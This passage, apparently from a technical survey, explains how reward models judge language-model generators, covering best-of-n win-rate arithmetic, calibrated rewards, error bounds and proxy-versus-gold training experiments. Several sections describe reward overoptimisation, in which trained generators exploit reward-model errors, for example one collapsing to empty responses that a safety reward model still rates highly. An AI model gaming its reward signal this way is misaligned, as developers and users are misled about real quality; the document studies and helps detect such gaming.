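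More prompts do not reduce the disagreement between rows. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by prompted judges, where only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from a judge's favouritism towards particular systems. The same arithmetic applies to reward models. Suppose their errors on a pair of generators have a standard deviation of 5 points. With one reward model and 805 prompts, the total standard error is about 5.3 points. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it only to 5.0, while keeping the original prompts and using four reward models with independent errors lowers it to about 3.0.

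Repeated responses are necessary to tell a real interaction on individual prompts from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per combination of system, item and judge for this reason. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which also concerns prompted judges, uses several responses per scenario to estimate separately how much scores vary across scenarios, responses and judges. With scalar reward models, the generators must supply the repetition by each answering every prompt at least twice. The reward models can all score the same responses, so adding a row to the table takes little compute, but adding a column requires new responses from both generators.

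## Experiments in which a generator was optimised against a reward model

Developers use reward models to optimise a generator, by training it or by selecting among its responses, and then report its win rate over the earlier version. Both methods favour responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. If the same reward model also computes the win rate, a high win rate shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people would prefer the new responses.

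### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model and needs no training. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. Adding this selection step to a generator creates a new one, which researchers often compare with the original that returns a single draw.

Under the reward model that made the selection, simple counting gives the win probability. Put the $n$ responses together with the single response they compete against. All $n+1$ are independent draws from the same generator, so without ties each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The single response wins only if it is the highest, which has probability $1/(n+1)$. Best-of-n therefore wins with probability

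$$W=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This gives 80% for $n=4$ and 94% for $n=16$. The odds are $n$ to 1, so the Elo lead is $400\log_{10}n$, or 241 points for $n=4$ and 482 for $n=16$.

The derivation does not depend on what the reward measures. If a reward model gave every text a random number, best-of-4 would still win 80% of comparisons under that model, while human voters would split evenly. An 80% win rate for best-of-4 is therefore not evidence of better responses when the same reward model both selects and judges them.

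Ties can only lower best-of-$n$'s win probability against the original generator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound. One of their examples is a generator with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the better one 94% of the time, but the original generator also returns it half the time, so the two often tie. With ties counted as half, best-of-4 wins 72%, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large $n$ is.

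Researchers often plot win rates against the KL divergence between the new generator and the original, which is the average log ratio of new to old probabilities. For best-of-n, the usual formula for this divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, too, is only an upper bound. It grows without limit as n increases, but in the same example, with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69.

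### The calibrated reward

A response's rank among the reference generator's possible responses to the same prompt is its *calibrated reward*. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define it as the chance that the response outscores a fresh draw from the reference generator, with ties counted as half:

$$C_B(x,y)=P\big(r(x,b)<r(x,y)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(r(x,b)=r(x,y)\big).$$

A response that outscores 90% of generator B's responses has a calibrated reward of 0.9. Averaging this chance over A's responses and over prompts gives the chance that A outscores B:

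$$W(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x,a}\big[C_B(x,a)\big].$$

If A's responses to three prompts have calibrated rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the expected win rate over B on those responses is 70%.

If there are no ties, the reference generator's calibrated rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under any reward model. Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest calibrated reward among $n$ samples. This reward is below $t$ with probability $t^n$ and has mean $n/(n+1)$, which matches the result from counting.

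Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the mean raw reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting generator. If the calibrated reward replaces the raw reward, the same procedure maximises the win probability over the starting generator, minus the same penalty. A response with an enormous raw reward then counts no more than any other response at the top of the ranking. Balashankar and colleagues report that using the calibrated reward reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors in their experiments.

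They also point out that a win rate between single responses can be misleading if users will run the generator with best-of-n. Suppose every response of a trained generator has a calibrated reward of 0.6, so it beats the starting generator 60% of the time. If both now use best-of-4, the trained generator still returns a response at 0.6, but the starting generator returns the best of four responses whose calibrated rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All four fall below 0.6 only $0.6^4\approx 13\%$ of the time, so the trained generator loses 87% of comparisons. Training with a reward adapted to best-of-n improved win rates under best-of-n by up to 3% to 8%, as decided by a separate judge.

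### How the true win probability can fall

Optimisation becomes *overoptimisation* when the reward keeps rising but quality falls. Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that it gives the highest scores to the worst 1 in 200. A single draw is rarely one of these, but best-of-$n$ returns one whenever the $n$ draws include any, which becomes more likely as $n$ grows.

| $n$ | Win probability under the reward model | True win probability |
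|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 79% |
| 16 | 94% | 87% |
| 64 | 98% | 72% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 28% |

The reward model misorders only 1% of pairs drawn from the original generator, and an ordinary accuracy test would rate it as excellent.

Sriraman and Block bound the damage using this pairwise error, $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the $n$ draws, so no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before. A misordered pair also becomes at most $n$ times as likely when best-of-n supplies one side of the comparison. The win probabilities under the reward model and the true reward therefore differ by at most $n\varepsilon$, and without ties under the reward model,

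$$W_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{n}{n+1}-n\varepsilon.$$

With an error of 1%, the bound guarantees a win probability of 76% for $n=4$ and 78% for $n=16$, but only 34% for $n=64$. The guarantee peaks at 81% for $n=9$. With an error above 8.3%, no value of $n$ guarantees even 50%. The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors concentrate on the highest-scoring responses, so a reward model with a larger error may still help.

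The error has to be measured on pairs of responses that the same generator wrote for the same prompt, because pairs from two different language models are often easier to rank.

Sriraman and Block also propose a safer selection rule, which picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the responses instead of always taking the top one. Drawing more responses then makes the selection more precise but no more extreme. The error is at most $M\varepsilon$, however many responses the generator draws. In the example above, choosing from the top tenth of a large sample gives a true win probability of about 90%, which is higher than best-of-n achieves at any $n$.

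### Estimating best-of-n from logged responses

A developer who has logged ordinary responses with a trusted outcome for each can estimate the true performance of best-of-n without deploying it. The outcome $y$ might be whether the answer was correct or whether a person preferred it to generator B's answer. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reweights these outcomes by how much more often best-of-n would return each response than ordinary sampling would.

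Let $u$ be the share of the generator's responses to the prompt that score lower than the logged one. Best-of-n returns the logged response if it is one of the $n$ draws and the other $n-1$ all score lower. Without ties, this makes the response $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as in a single draw, so over $N$ logged prompts the estimate is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N n\,u_i^{\,n-1}\,y_i.$$

For $n=4$, a response at rank 0.9 gets a weight of 2.9, and one at rank 0.5 gets 0.5. When $y$ records wins and losses against B, the result is best-of-n's win rate over B. Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on average outcomes such as correctness, not on win rates.

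The ranks are unknown, but a developer can estimate them by drawing and scoring more responses to each prompt. Putting an estimated rank into $u^{n-1}$ would introduce a bias, so Schweisthal and colleagues instead count the groups of $n-1$ extra responses that all score lower than the logged one. For example, if $n=4$ and nine of ten extra responses score lower, then all three responses score lower in 84 of the 120 possible groups of three, and the weight is $4\times84/120=2.8$.

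A large $n$ makes the estimate imprecise, because only the few logged responses near the top get much weight. If the ranks were known exactly, 1,000 logged outcomes would be as informative as about 440 equally weighted ones for $n=4$, about 120 for $n=16$ and only 8 for $n=256$. To reduce this noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts outcomes for the extra responses, and use the weighted logged outcomes to correct its errors. The estimate remains valid for large samples even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with $n=256$ and a faulty predictor, the predictions alone were off by 0.369 on average, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.003.

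They also had three language models answer 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from the test set GSM8K, with 512 stored responses to each. When OASST-RM-2.1, an older open reward model, selected from $n$ responses, the average reward kept rising with $n$, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Their cautious rule for choosing $n$ keeps single draws unless the data show an improvement with high confidence. It made fewer harmful choices than picking the $n$ with the best estimate.

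### Training under a proxy and a gold evaluator

The formula $n/(n+1)$ does not apply to a generator after training, because training can change its responses in any direction. Researchers study overoptimisation in this case by scoring the generator with two evaluators, a *proxy* that supplies the training signal and a gold reward model that serves as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, cite that work for the observation that proxy scores can rise while quality under a separate reference gets worse.

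Raychev and colleagues tested this for creative writing, using generative reward models that compare two stories and output a verdict. For their gold evaluator, they fine-tuned Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label more Reddit stories and trained ten smaller proxies, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Half of the proxies wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and the rest gave only a verdict.

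The generators learned by online direct preference optimisation. At each step, a generator wrote two new stories for each prompt, the proxy compared them in both orders, and training made the preferred story more likely. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a snapshot of the generator's responses to a fixed set of prompts. They fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the proxy's preferences between snapshots and another to the gold evaluator's. Each model fixes one rating at zero, so a proxy rating cannot be compared directly with a gold rating. The difference between two ratings from the same evaluator converts to a win probability through the Bradley–Terry formula.

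One run shows clear overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the rating of a 4-billion-parameter generator rose from 1808 to 1972 under its proxy, a reward model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The later version would beat the earlier one 72% of the time by the proxy's ratings, but only 15% of the time by the gold ratings. Single snapshots are noisy (another run's gold rating jumped by 128 points in ten steps), but a fall of 301 points is much larger.

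Accuracy on the Reddit stories did not predict which proxies would train the best generators. At every size, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold labels more often than the proxies that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only proxies produced generators with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference across all eight was 126 points in their favour. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five settings, but these intervals ignore variation between repeated training runs. Similarly, one proxy's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better generator than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

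This seems to contradict Frick and colleagues, who found that pairwise accuracy was the best predictor of a reward model's usefulness for training. But they had each reward model label one fixed set of responses from the starting generator. In online training the responses keep changing, and accuracy on human-written stories does little to predict how a proxy will judge stories that a generator has learned to write for it. The proxies also differed in both type and training method, so the results do not show that reasoning itself was harmful.

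The stories also lost variety despite high gold ratings. At the peak of one run, 94% of them opened with the same line. A win rate can miss this because it compares responses one prompt at a time, and a reader who sees only one story may like the opening. Counting repeated lines across prompts takes little computation and can detect the problem.

Raychev and colleagues also had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from generators at their gold peaks. Generators trained by verdict-only proxies won 42 (52.5%, interval 42% to 63%), which Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive about which type of proxy is better. However, the gold ratings for the same two settings predict about 60 wins (75%), well above the interval. At least part of their advantage in the gold ratings was therefore specific to the gold evaluator, or came from using that evaluator to choose the peaks.

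### Gains measured by the training evaluator

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether online training improves when an algorithm picks the most informative pairs for labelling. This method brought no consistent gain over random choice and took about 20 times as long per cycle. Many studies report only the win rate under the evaluator that supplied the training labels. This paper also reported accuracy on seven standard multiple-choice benchmarks, which involves no reward model.

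The labels came from a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork-Reward-V2), a safety reward model (Beaver), and judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B trained for harmlessness with random selection, averaged over three runs. The opponent is always Qwen3-1.7B before this training.

| Training and evaluation by | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy |
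|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 98% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | +0.5 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 61% | +1.2 points |
| Beaver | 60% | 0.0 points |

The highest win rate came with the largest loss of ability. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained under DeBERTa replied with a remark about an election. These win rates are not a sound basis for ranking the four training signals, because each evaluator graded the model it had been used to train.

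The most extreme case was Gemma-2B under Beaver. In a sample of 16 responses, the average length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, so every response was empty. The win rate was still above 70%. An empty response cannot contain anything harmful, which may explain why Beaver, a reward model for safety, scored it above the original responses. The averages over three runs are consistent with one run collapsing and two training normally. Selecting informative pairs prevented the collapse in this setting.

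Benchmark accuracy is good at detecting such collapses but reveals little about milder problems. A generator can answer multiple-choice questions as well as before and still have learned to flatter users or pad its answers. A very high win rate can also occur without a collapse. On helpfulness prompts, the trained Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 89% under DeBERTa, and its benchmark accuracy rose slightly. Oh and colleagues scored the trained generators only with the reward models that trained them, so their results do not show whether the gains would hold under a different evaluator.

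### Steering with one reward model and scoring with another

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changed the evaluator. It used a reward model to steer the generator's choice of tokens without changing the generator's weights. One method it used, ARGS, scores the partial response after each possible next token and adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability.

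Wang and colleagues propose steering with a transformed reward instead of the original. Suppose a generator gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values them at 1 and 2. Steering with these values at a moderate strength raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. Exaggerating the values to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. They model this as a Stackelberg game in which the first player commits to a reward and the generator then adapts to it. When rewards must stay between 0 and a maximum, the best choice gives the maximum to every response whose original reward is above a threshold for its prompt, and 0 to those below it. In practice, they replace the sharp step with a logistic curve.

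To test whether the gains depended on the reward model used for steering, they scored the responses with a different one. The table shows mean rewards. Oh and colleagues used the same Skywork-Qwen model.

| Steering | Evaluation | Original reward | Shaped reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 | 0.31 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | −4.58 | −4.52 | 0.06 |

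Shaping still had an advantage in all three cases, although the last gain is small and is reported without a standard error. The test does not include the unsteered generator, so it cannot show whether steering itself improved the responses under the second reward model.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagree by having each rank ten responses from one Qwen3 model to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM ordered 31% of pairs differently from Skywork-Llama and 40% differently from Skywork-Qwen. It chose the same best response as Skywork-Llama on 36% of prompts and as Skywork-Qwen on 20%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the greater disagreement explains the smaller gain in the last row. But the two gains, 0.31 and 0.06, are on different reward scales, so comparing their sizes means little.

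GPT-4 served as another outside check, using 300 prompts per comparison. On average, it rated the responses from shaped rewards as better than or equal to those from the original reward 67% of the time. This figure counts ties as wins. It would also be 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties and the two methods split the rest evenly, so the result is weak evidence without the number of ties.

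As Wang and colleagues increased the steering strength of ordinary ARGS, the average reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered generator's fell below 40%. That share includes ties, so GPT-4 preferred the unsteered response outright in more than 60% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence of harm than a share below 40% that excluded ties. Capping the reward for each token at 2 gave lower average rewards but prevented this decline.

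### When a separate evaluator is a real check

A second reward model should give a lower win rate than the one that guided the optimisation, even without overoptimisation. If the two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution on each prompt and they disagree on 31% of pairs, a best-of-4 win rate of 80% under the first becomes about 67% under the second. With disagreement on 40% of pairs, it becomes about 59%. A drop from 80% to 59% may therefore reflect only ordinary disagreement between the reward models. A win rate that falls under the second model while it keeps rising under the first suggests overoptimisation, and detecting this requires measuring both at several stages of optimisation.

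A second reward model can reveal only errors that it does not share with the first. In the example with 1 in 200 faulty responses, best-of-64 has a true win probability of 72%. A second reward model that overrates the same responses would give 98%, while one that makes as many mistakes on different responses would give about 71%. These two second models both have a pairwise error of 1%, so an ordinary accuracy test could not distinguish them. Optimisation favours responses that the first model overrates, so even a small overlap in errors can matter if it lies among the responses that the first model scores highest.

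In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold evaluator supplied the proxies' training labels, and all the evaluators were Qwen3 models, so a family bias could affect both gold and proxy ratings. The gold evaluator also gave only verdicts, like the more successful proxies. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuned evaluators may revert to their base model's preferences on unfamiliar responses, which would favour proxies similar to the gold evaluator. The gold evaluator still shows clearly when a proxy's gains do not carry over, as in the run that lost 301 points, but gains under both evaluators are weaker evidence of improvement.

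An evaluator also becomes less independent when researchers use it to choose the result. If they pick the best of 47 training snapshots by gold rating, the winning rating is partly luck. Scoring the chosen snapshot on new prompts removes the luck but not the effect of any bias in the gold evaluator on the choice, so the final comparison needs an evaluator that wasn't used in training or selection.

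Evaluators that agree on the starting generator's responses may disagree on the optimised generator's responses that the first reward model scores highest. These responses are therefore the most informative to check, and developers who can obtain only a few human votes or program checks should use them here first.
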